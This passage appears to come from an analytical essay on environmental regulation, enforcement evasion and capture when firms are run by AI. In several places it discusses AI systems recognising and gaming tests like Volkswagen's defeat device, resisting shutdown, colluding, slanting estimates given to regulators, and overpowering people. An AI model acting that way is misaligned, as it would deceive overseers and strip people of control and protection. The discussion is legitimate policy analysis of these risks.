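Suppose the law limits each Case B firm to 40 units, which costs it 1,800 a year compared with emitting 100. The regulator inspects a quarter of the firms each year. It warns violators in good standing and puts them on the list, and it fines those already on the list 6,000. A listed firm that cheats can expect to pay 1,500 a year in fines, 300 less than complying costs. But if it complies, it has a one-in-four chance each year of getting off the list, after which it can cheat without paying anything until an inspection catches it. For a firm that values next year's money at 95% of this year's, that chance is worth about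 814, more than the 300 it would save by cheating, so it complies.

Over time, about half of the firms are on the list and obey the limit, and no firm ever pays a fine. The other half emit 100 units each. Total emissions therefore average about 7,000 units, which is still above the threshold.

The EPA treats repeat offenders more harshly, with high fines and the label of "high priority violator". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that without this escalation, air pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage the same.

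*Regulatory Dealing* suggests another explanation, that the EPA tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. *Truth or Consequences?* (1996) considers firms that have to report their own violations. Lower fines can increase these firms' compliance, probably because they become more willing to admit violations, which the regulator can then order them to correct. Part of the paradox may also come from combining different kinds of violation. In Norway, minor violations are common and rarely fined, while serious ones are less common and carry a credible threat of harsh punishment, much as Becker's model would predict.

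AI-run firms might be harder to influence in these ways. Harrington's watch list depends on firms caring about future money, and a firm that could double its money in a year would value next year's money at half of this year's. In the example, the chance of getting off the list would then be worth exactly 300, just enough to make up the difference. If the firm could grow any faster, it would cheat all the time.

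People may comply partly because they don't calculate exactly what they would gain by breaking the rules. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. They attribute the difference to limits on people's ability to find the best strategy. An AI system with fewer such limits might exploit gaps in enforcement that a human manager would overlook. Some firms also comply even when they expect no penalty, but whether AI-run firms would do so depends on their objectives.

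### Deceiving the test

A firm can also lower its chance of being caught. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

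Official tests did not reveal Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and it has cost the company more than €30 billion. American courts also sent two of its employees to prison.

In the hundred-firm example, a firm that could reduce the detection rate from 60% to 10% would emit 90 units and keep 4,050 after expected penalties, compared with 800 if it paid the tax. It would therefore spend up to 3,250 a year on concealment, about four times what it could earn honestly. Continuous monitors, like those in the American sulphur programme, make concealment harder than occasional tests do, but only if the firm cannot alter their readings.

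Volkswagen's engineers could confess, investigators could question them, and the regulator could refuse to approve the company's next cars. An AI-run firm might have no employee who knew about a similar fraud, and its AI systems might detect a test from signs that no engineer would have thought to use. Even a regulator with its own instruments would have to keep the firm from recognising them.

### Sanctions on a firm without people

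Much of the law assumes that an offender has money, freedom or a reputation to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines whether this applies to AI agents that carry out tasks for people, such as booking travel or running an online shop. By default, such agents do not explicitly value money, freedom or reputation, so it is unclear how fines, prison sentences or social stigma would deter them.

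Giving them these values could make matters worse. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Punishment would also not prevent mistakes, however heavy the fine, and Kolt points out that many of the harms AI agents cause come from a lack of competence in unfamiliar situations.

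A fine can still work on an AI-run firm for the same reason a tax can, as long as the firm has to buy what it needs. Sanctions on the firm's equipment depend even less on the AI systems' goals.

| Sanction | Effect on a firm run by people | Effect on an AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Reduces the owners' profit | Leaves less for inputs, if it has to buy them |
| Prison | Frightens managers | None if nobody manages it |
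| Bad publicity | Drives away customers and staff | Little if it sells to other AI-run firms |
| Seizing its plant | Stops production | Stops production, though copies of its software may survive elsewhere |
| Cutting off its electricity or data connections | Stops most production | Stops most production unless it has its own supply |
| Withholding chips or spare parts | Slows production | Slows production until it can make its own |

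Disconnection would set a fast-growing firm back further than a slow-growing one. If a firm and its rivals all double in size every year, a six-month shutdown leaves it at 71% of their size, and a year's shutdown leaves it at half. It stays that far behind as long as they all keep growing at the same rate. If they all grew 3% a year instead, a year's shutdown would leave it only 3% behind. A firm that pursued fast growth would have a strong reason to obey anyone who controlled its power supply.

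But the threat has to be believable. Kolt notes that shutting down an AI agent may be impractical where people depend heavily on its work, or where the agent can resist. If a firm supplied electricity to hospitals, a government might hesitate to disconnect it for breaching its emissions limit. Officials could make the threat more credible by keeping spare capacity under their own control and by requiring switches that let them shut down one plant at a time.

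Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with firms that worked much faster than they did. Other AI systems could monitor the firms, but Kolt warns that these monitors may have the same faults as the systems they watch. Kolt also warns that monitoring only identifies problems. To stop a firm from causing harm, someone still has to be able to turn off its power.

### When the firms are stronger

If AI-run firms could defend their plants and make their own inputs, people might no longer be able to apply any of these sanctions. Economists have studied societies in which no one has power over the strongest party.

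John Umbeck used the California gold rush in a 1981 work to argue that property rights ultimately rest on force. The region had no effective law for dividing up its gold-bearing land in 1848, so the miners agreed on their own rules, mostly without bloodshed. Umbeck reasoned that no miner would accept less land than he could win and hold by fighting. Guns made the men about equally dangerous, so they settled on roughly equal claims. By the same reasoning, a peaceful agreement between people and much stronger firms would give people only what they could have defended by force.

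Stergios Skaperdas (1992) modelled two parties that divide their resources between production and arms when neither has secure property. The parties in his model may cooperate, but one may still dominate the other. Other things being equal, the party whose resources are less productive has more power, because it gives up less output when it spends on arms. This might seem to favour people, whose work would be worth little next to that of AI systems.

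But people would also have far fewer resources. Suppose each side's share of what the two produce equals its share of all spending on arms. In Case B, the firms together gain 500,000 a year. If they spent a fifth of that on arms, people with an income of 50,000 could spend all of it on arms and still get only a third of the output. If the firms' gains grew tenfold, people's share would fall below 5%.

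*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) leaves out the resources lost in fighting. Everyone in the model has a known rank in strength, and a stronger party can take anything a weaker one holds. The outcome is the same as if the parties chose in order of strength, each taking what it likes best from what is left.

Suppose three AI-run firms are stronger than people and there are 100 units of land. If each firm can use only 30 units, people get the last 10. If the strongest firm can always use more, it takes all 100 and leaves none for its rivals or for people. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that consumption has a limit, which is reasonable for people, who can eat only so much. A firm that turned every gain into new factories might be limited only by the planet's resources.

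Under standard assumptions, the outcome in their model is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, though it can leave some people with nothing. The result applies to goods that one party takes for itself, and Rubinstein says he would add the usual warnings about externalities when teaching the model. Efficiency is less likely once the parties produce things, because the strongest may choose a method without considering the others. If a clean process and a dirty one made the same product at the same cost, a firm would have no reason to choose the clean one.

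The model also shows why redistribution would be difficult. In a market, a government can tax the rich and then let people trade, but Piccione observes that if nobody can redistribute power in the jungle, nobody can redistribute resources either. The change might not look violent, because, as Rubinstein notes, the weaker party may hand over its goods without resistance when everyone knows who is stronger. The model leaves out alliances, which might help people if some of the firms took their side.

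*Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules* repeats an old warning that a government strong enough to make everyone contribute to the common good can also abuse its power. Tarko asks what would give such a government a reason to create fair property rights. The danger would grow if the government relied on AI systems for its police and army. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their neighbours, but AI systems might obey it. AI systems might also refuse an order to switch off a factory.

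### Shulman's reply to Critch

Governments are still much stronger than any company, and the researcher Carl Shulman used this fact to challenge Critch's story of the production web soon after it appeared in 2021. He pointed out that the major powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest enough not to hide a coming catastrophe, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. Shulman expected governments to act on that warning.

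He also thought they would be able to. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion at the time, and China's was over $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown. They were few enough to strike a bargain, and rich enough to accept large costs while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in the same exchange, argued that restraint would be cheap. By his estimate, someone who reinvested 95% of their income while others reinvested 99% would lose about half of their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to a third.)

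Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction this century. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advisers, though he thought they probably would not. Another participant suggested that leaders might hand military decisions to AI systems that were honest but bad at judging the danger of war. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given that control should also be able to forecast the danger.

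His reply assumes that the advisers are honest, which means that developers have largely solved the problem of making an AI system serve the person it works for. If governments' advisers shared a hidden fault with the firms' systems, there might be no warning. His reply also assumes that leaders would believe the advisers even when the firms' systems disagreed.

Honest advice may not be enough if the danger is gradual and uncertain. Scientists report every year on the planetary boundaries that humanity has crossed, but governments have not brought humanity back within them. Shulman expected leaders to take the threat of extinction more seriously than climate change, because extinction would kill them too. That is plausible if an adviser says that the air will run out in three years, but less so if the forecast is a 5% chance of catastrophe in forty years, when today's leaders will be out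 of office and perhaps dead.

The reply also depends on governments still being the stronger side when the warning comes. Shulman himself said that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the major powers in AI capabilities or weapons before those powers could stop them. If the powers' industrial capacity did not grow, a group of firms with 1% of it would catch up in less than seven doublings. At Binder's rates, that would take at most about fourteen years. Governments that automated their own industry could stay ahead for longer, but they would then depend on the kind of systems they might later have to switch off.

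## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. A government that could shut down a factory may still leave it running if the firm that owns it has enough influence over the officials in charge. In Case B of the hundred-firm example, where all the harm falls on people, capture could mean that a tax or cap remains law but the firms emit almost as much as before.

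### How industries acquire regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Most economists had once assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler's idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

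Stigler reasoned that the state can lawfully coerce, which no firm can do. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products or fix prices. It often prefers limits on rivals to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

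He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take business from the railways. Lorries competed best over short distances. States where the average rail journey was short, and the railways had most to lose, tended to set stricter limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

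Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses little. Stigler took this point from Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), and concluded that a small group of producers will organise better than a large number of consumers. Suppose 10,000 people live near the hundred firms. Cutting emissions from 100 units to 40 costs each firm 1,800 and spares each person 36 of harm. If preparing for and attending a public hearing costs 100, every firm has enough at stake to send someone, but no resident has enough at stake to go.

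In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman described a regulator who wants political support from both sides, so gives neither side everything it wants. If the regulator in Case B counts each unit of money the firms gain as worth w units of harm to people, it chooses the emissions level q at which w(100 − q) = 60.

| Weight on the firms' gains (w) | Emissions per firm | Total emissions | Gain minus harm, per firm |
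|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 70 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 3 | 80 | 8,000 | 0 |
| No regulation | 100 | 10,000 | −1,000 |

Even a regulator who favours the firms three to one makes them cut their emissions by a fifth, because the first cuts cost them very little and prevent a lot of harm to people. But favouring the firms two to one is enough to push total emissions past the earlier threshold of 6,000.

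Peltzman has since defended a less absolute version of Stigler's main insight. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the 2010 American banking reforms, which were meant to make banks safer. Complying was so expensive that many small banks closed, which helped the large ones.

Gary Becker modelled politics in 1983 as a contest between pressure groups. When a policy harms its victims more than it helps its beneficiaries, the victims have more reason to fight it than the beneficiaries have to defend it. Competition between groups can therefore push governments to correct market failures as well as to favour the powerful. In Case B, people have twice as much at stake as the firms in limiting each firm to 40 units. But with the income of 50,000 from the bargaining example, they cannot spend nearly as much as the limit is worth to them.

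### What the legislature does not know

A regulator can do favours for an industry more easily when nobody else can check the regulator's work. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models this with three parties: a legislature that sets the rules, a firm that knows its own costs, and an agency that may discover those costs and reports to the legislature. If revealing the costs would lead to stricter rules, the firm has a reason to pay the agency to keep quiet.

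In the example of the hundred firms from the discussion of thresholds, each firm's marginal benefit from emitting is either 100 − q or 140 − q. Leaving any threshold aside, the efficient limits are 40 and 80 units respectively. If the true benefit is 100 − q, a firm gains 3,200 at 40 units and 4,800 at 80, so the hundred firms together would pay the agency up to 160,000 to report 140 − q. The false report would be worth nothing to them if the legislature could see the true benefit.

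Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what the firms can gain from the agency's decision. The legislature could fix the limit at 60 units whatever the agency reports. Society would lose 200 per firm, because 60 is too high in one case and too low in the other, but nobody would have a reason to bribe the agency. As a compromise, the legislature could set the limit at 50 or 70, depending on the agency's report, which would halve the possible bribe and lose only 50 per firm.

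The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* presents a model in which an industry has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because an agency can help the industry just by hiding information. The group with the most money therefore does not automatically win.

Officials may also favour an industry without taking anything from it, because after years among its managers they may come to see its problems as the managers do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, predicted it in 1892 when he advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission. The older the commission got, he said, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Rules against bribery do not prevent cultural capture, because the officials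 are honest and believe they are serving the public.

### Evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney's letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Critics of a regulator often treat the letter, or similar evidence, as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murder because he argued with his father a few days before the father died. Almost every rule benefits someone, and a firm may benefit from a rule it did nothing to obtain.

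They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, caused by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do the following:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant to bring this about and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it

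Lobbying satisfies only part of the last condition. A firm that asks for a weaker rule has acted with intent, but the regulator may refuse, or may agree because the firm is right.

The offshore-oil regulator at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill shows how hard the tests are to pass. Its inspectors socialised with oil managers, and commentators called it a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, cite research by Christopher Carrigan that found pressure not only from industry but also from voters and elected politicians. Those voters and politicians had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile, collecting revenue from drilling and making drilling safe.

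New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that the definition is so demanding that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss concede much of this. Even for the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which let no new major airline start for decades, they find intent and action hard to prove. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that laws passed by Congress and upheld by the courts could serve as one measure of the public interest. This measure makes the tests easier to apply to an agency, but it fails when an industry has bought the law itself. Cultural capture is even harder to prove. Engstrom (2013) argues that it starts to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose.

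Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so they would usually repair a regulator instead of abolishing it. That is sensible for most industries, but near a threshold even weak capture can allow a catastrophe. In the table above, a regulator who allows 70 units per firm is only weakly captured, because people suffer less ordinary harm than they would at 100, but total emissions of 7,000 would still set off the catastrophe.

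### A bought law and a rescued rule

Few cases come as close to passing all the tests as one in Ohio, because the company admitted paying for official favours. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the electricity company FirstEnergy admitted that it had given $4.3 million to a consultant shortly before he became head of the commission that regulated it, in return for help once he was in office. The consultant denied wrongdoing and died before trial. Prosecutors said that a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives had received about $60 million in the same scheme. In 2019 the legislature passed a law that made customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two old coal plants, lowered the state's target for renewable power and ended its energy-saving requirements. A jury convicted the speaker in 2023.

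The law was not entirely bad for the environment, because the nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide. Investigators could prove intent and action because people had moved money through bank accounts, talked by phone and, in some cases, cooperated with the FBI.

In early 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to loosen or drop its limits on lead in petrol, as refiners and makers of lead additives wanted. Health researchers responded with a national survey in which the lead in Americans' blood had fallen along with the lead in petrol. The agency tightened the limits later that year, and in 1985 it ordered a much deeper cut, which refiners met partly by trading credits. Refiners were also divided, because small ones had been allowed looser limits than large ones.

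Public attention can have the same effect on a legislature. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's strong objections, after the press reported on Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump. Moss and Carpenter report that mine safety regulators also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. The slow loss of oxygen or farmland might never produce an event that draws such attention.

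### AI companies and their regulators today

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors published interviews with 17 experts on how the AI industry influences American policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Stigler described the opposite problem, in which firms use regulation against their rivals. When firms weaken regulation instead, Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive" capture, and they think it is now the more common kind. The interviews show what informed people suspected, but they cannot prove that capture had occurred.

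AI-related spending on elections has grown quickly. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Both are attempts to influence policy, but neither is evidence of capture by itself.

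Disputes over data centres bear more directly on habitability. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and find ways to exempt them from full environmental reviews. The industry had wanted faster permits. But an elected president announced the policy openly and defended it as being in the national interest, so to call this regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that the industry caused the change and that the change harmed the public.

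In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI began powering a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines that had no air permits. The county health department held that turbines on a site for less than a year did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs the following spring. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15. The public record does not establish why the county allowed turbines to run without permits. A captured regulator might do this, but so might an understaffed one that accepted a company's reading of an unclear rule.

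Companies also have reasons to keep their environmental data private. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the concentration of power, weak governance and opacity among the conditions behind AI's environmental risks. It calls for independent verification to replace companies' self-reported figures.

### Capture by AI-run firms

If AI-run firms held most of the economy's wealth, they could easily outspend voters. In Case B, abolishing a limit of 40 units is worth 180,000 a year to the firms, more than three times people's total income. Once the firms' gains have grown tenfold, abolishing the limit is worth 1.8 million a year. Each policy they won would also give them more to spend on winning the next one, a feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

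The firms might be able to influence a regulator with threats instead of bribes. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which an industry threatens a regulator with political or legal retaliation. If the regulator gives in, the industry spends nothing on retaliation. AI systems could also make lawsuits very cheap to prepare, so a small agency might face a thousand well-argued challenges to one rule and settle most of them.

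Laffont and Tirole's problem would also get worse if the firms used processes that no person had studied. The agency might then have no independent way to tell whether halving a plant's emissions would be cheap or ruinous. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that in very complex industries, even a regulator that doesn't want to favour firms may have to rely on what they tell it. He adds that the resulting regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no rules at all.

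The agency might turn to AI for help, and the most capable systems might come from the firms it regulates. Government offices already buy AI from the leading developers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their products for $1. Such offers can save public money, but an agency that reorganises its work around one supplier's system may find it hard to switch to another.

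Suppose the regulator in Case B uses such a system to estimate the harm from each unit of emissions, and gets 30 instead of 60. The regulator sets a tax of 30, each firm emits 70 units, and the total passes the threshold of 6,000. Every official has acted honestly, and the error may look like an ordinary scientific judgement. This would resemble cultural capture, except that one system could give the same slanted estimate to every agency in the world at once.

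Carpenter and Moss's test of intent might also fail to detect this bias. Developers might have trained it into the system by accident, and the firms would benefit without having done anything. That would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, though the effect on air quality would be the same. If a firm's AI system had planned the bias, investigators might find a record of the plan in that system's logs, provided the firm kept the logs and let investigators read them.

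The last problem is the state's source of revenue. A state that relied on taxes from AI-run firms would have less reason to listen to its citizens, like the rentier states described earlier. A pollution tax also creates a conflict between raising revenue and cutting emissions. In Case B, a tax of 60 raises 240,000, but a government that cared only about revenue would choose a tax of 50, which raises 250,000 and leaves emissions at 5,000 units.

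Even a government that only wants revenue halves emissions, so this is less alarming than it appears. But such a government would also welcome more firms. With 200 firms and the same tax, revenue doubles to 500,000 and emissions reach 10,000 units. The government could lower emissions only by giving up revenue, and the citizens who wanted it to do so would no longer be funding its schools or army.

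### Counterweights

Conflicts between firms can help a regulator. Railways and lorry owners each had reasons to point out the other's faults. The hundred firms would all like to be rid of a limit on emissions, so they might keep quiet about one another's cheating, but a reward could persuade one to report the rest. Suppose every firm secretly emits 100 units under a limit of 40, and the fine is 60 for each of the 60 hidden units, or 3,600 per firm. If one firm reported the other 99 and received a tenth of the fines, it would collect about 35,600, nearly twenty times what its secret emissions are worth to it in a year.

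However, the regulator has to want the information and be able to collect the fines. Firms that run on the same AI model might also predict one another's choices well enough to all stay silent. In a production web, firms could stop selling parts to an informer that reported them.

Independent AI auditors could reduce the regulator's dependence on what firms tell it. Kwak recommends that agencies employ "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view, and a second AI system could do this cheaply. The second system would help most if it came from a different developer and was trained on different data. Two auditors that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may still miss one in ten if both are versions of the same system. The public would also have to pay for the auditors, since a firm that chose its own auditor could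 choose a lenient one.

Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that splitting authority among several regulators can make collusion harder, because a firm has to win over all of them. McCarty's work suggests a limit to this argument. If the problem is that nobody in government understands the industry, several small agencies may understand it even less than one large one.

Firms have less to gain from influencing officials when rules leave those officials no discretion. A fixed cap, a published formula for the fine and a deposit the regulator already holds would all reduce the number of decisions open to influence. Courts can help enforce such rules, and American federal judges, who serve for life, are probably harder to capture than most officials. In Laffont and Tirole's model, however, a fixed limit causes a loss because it is wrong whenever conditions differ from the average.

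Someone can still change the rule, as happened with Canada's consumer carbon charge and the American sulphur market. Lawmakers could make a cap harder to loosen by requiring a large majority in two successive parliaments. They would have to do this before the firms could buy that majority, because after that the same requirement would stop people from tightening a weak cap.

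## Reasons to comply without being forced

If AI-run firms captured the state or outgrew it, nobody could force them to comply with pollution limits. They might still comply for their own reasons. One is that they need cooling and a stable climate, but that would lead them to protect only what machines use. Writers on AI have suggested four others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
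| Shared law | AI systems need secure property among themselves. Robbing people would make that property less secure. | AI systems leave people's property alone |
| Gains from trade | People can sell something that AI systems want. Years of trade bring in more than an attack would. | AI systems do not attack people |
| Obedience by design | Developers can build AI systems that obey the law even against their owners' orders. The law protects habitability. | Firms stay within the limits when nobody is watching |
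| Low cost | AI systems serve their owners, or care at least a little about people. Sparing people costs a rich economy very little. | AI systems spare people |

Protecting human lives, human wealth or the environment does not guarantee protecting the other two. Firms could honour every bank account while the air became unbreathable. They could keep everyone alive in sealed buildings on a planet without farmland, or they could stop polluting and take everybody's savings.

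### A shared legal order

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and people obey the same law. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs affordable goods and protection from theft, but she does not need the locals to want her skills or share her opinions. Hanson expects that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" at the edge of the robots' economy.

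Some readers replied that robots might simply exterminate people. Hanson answered in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that workers today could rob or kill the retired, but don't. The robbers would first have to organise, which takes effort. Once organised, they could more easily rob another group, so everyone who took part would have to worry about being next.

Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AI-run firms own the rest. If the firms took people's wealth and divided it in proportion to their own, each would become about 1% richer. A firm should refuse to join in if the robbery would add more than about one percentage point to the chance that other firms later take everything it has. Being poorer would weaken people's bargaining position, but it would also give firms less to gain from robbing them, so if people owned only 0.01%, a much smaller risk would be enough to deter a firm.

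People fear being robbed next when they don't know where the robbers will stop, and a law can make that clear. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided up land that Native American tribes held in common and let the US government sell what it classed as surplus. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Settlers who bought the surplus land had little reason to fear for their own deeds, because the Act applied only to tribes. A law could draw an equally clear line between people and machines.

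*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a case that fits Hanson's argument better. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. This damaged trade, much as Hanson would expect, but the Inquisition lasted until 1821.

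Hanson's argument also depends on robots living and working among people, using the same institutions and gaining power gradually. He reasons that violence is more common between groups that live apart. A production web whose firms deal mainly with one another would have few ties to people, and an industry that doubled every year or two would gain power quickly.

Even firms that never stole anything could make the planet uninhabitable. In Case B of the hundred-firm example, where all the harm falls on people, the firms could pay every debt and still emit 100 units each. This would not be theft, because nobody owns the air and a farmer whose soil had turned to dust would still own the land. Pollution that harmed only people would not make other firms fear for their factories, so the deterrent to theft would not apply. The law could treat such pollution as a violation of people's rights, but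 the firms would not need that law to deal with one another.

Hanson's argument would therefore protect mostly wealth, though wealth could help with the rest. If people owned enough shares to receive 180,000 a year from the hundred firms, they could barely afford to pay the firms to cut emissions to 40 units, perhaps through bargaining agents like Krier's. Their income would also grow with the firms' gains. But people would have to own the shares before their work lost its value, and the poorer half of humanity has only about 2% of the world's wealth.

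### Gains from trade

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a reason not to attack people that does not depend on what AI systems need from one another. They start with a game between people and an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. If the two sides ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A promise not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it.

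One proposal is to give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make small deals that a court can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, and each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack, and the trade can continue.

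This calculation treats a gain in ten years as equal to a gain today. Discounting future gains can make an attack more profitable than trade however long trade lasts, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. For an AI system that values next year's money at 95% of this year's, trade is more profitable only if there are at least 86 deals a year. If the system could double its money in a year, and so valued next year's money at half of this year's, it would need at least 1,155. The requirement would be easier to meet if the value of each deal grew with the economy, but people's work might not become more valuable that quickly.

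Trust is also a problem, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade would leave both sides better off. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 in total, an AI system would do better to attack if it thought people were more likely than not to attack. If trade were worth 10,000, it would attack only if it thought the chance of people attacking was above five in six. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because people would be giving something up to show that they intend to cooperate.

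Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can encourage peace. Research has found that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases were people who needed food and air, so the findings may not apply to trade between people and AIs.

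Trade also requires people to have something to sell. They could sell land and minerals only once, so in the long run they would have to sell their labor. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually become better than people at every useful task, though perhaps later than many predict. They argue that people might still find work through comparative advantage, which means giving up less than someone else does to perform a task.

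Suppose a robot can repair a server in an hour, using one kilowatt-hour of electricity and an hour on an advanced chip, while a person needs five hours. If chips are scarce and the firm could earn €100 by using the chip for other work during that hour, it makes more money by paying a person €50 for the repair. This remains true however capable the AI system becomes, because its time on the chip also becomes more valuable.

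The result changes if energy is scarce instead. Humanity's energy use averages about 2.5 kilowatts per person, so supporting the worker for five hours takes 12.5 kilowatt-hours, while the robot needs one. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that powerful AI would end the shortage, for example by developing fusion reactors. But on Earth, more fusion power would mean more waste heat. Limiting energy use to protect the climate would keep energy scarce, and the energy needed to support people would then be a reason not to employ them.

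Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work often no longer paid for their keep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would not restrain an AI system that could defeat people at almost no loss to itself and had no use for them. They would therefore attach duties to an AI system's rights, such as a duty not to buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight. Someone would have to enforce these duties, so they would not help once people could no longer compel the firms.

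Trade, if it worked, would protect the lives and pay of people whose work was worth something. It would do much less for the environment, because pollution is neither an attack nor a breach of contract with a trading partner. A firm whose emissions killed workers would itself bear only a hundredth of the lost trade, as in Case A. The firms might also find it cheaper to cool the workers' buildings than to cool the planet.

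### Obedience by design

Firms might obey environmental law even when they had nothing to gain from people, if their AI systems were unwilling to break it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents this way. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the proposal covers systems able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer. That would include most of the work of managing a firm.

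Cullen O'Keefe set out the idea earlier in *Law-Following AI 1*. A law-following system complies with a defined set of human rules as if they applied to it as they do to a person, whether or not the person it works for wants it to. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies the main legal innovation as giving AI agents duties without legal personhood and the full rights that come with it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal, by contrast, depends on an AI system having property that a court can take away.

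Law-following AI could protect the environment more directly than trade or property rights could. If the law capped the hundred firms' emissions at 4,000 units, each firm would stop at 40 even though nobody could fine it for emitting more. Law-following AI could also make agreements between firms more reliable. If the law required firms to stop trading with polluters, law-following firms would do so even at a loss. Barrett doubted that the parties to a treaty would do the same.

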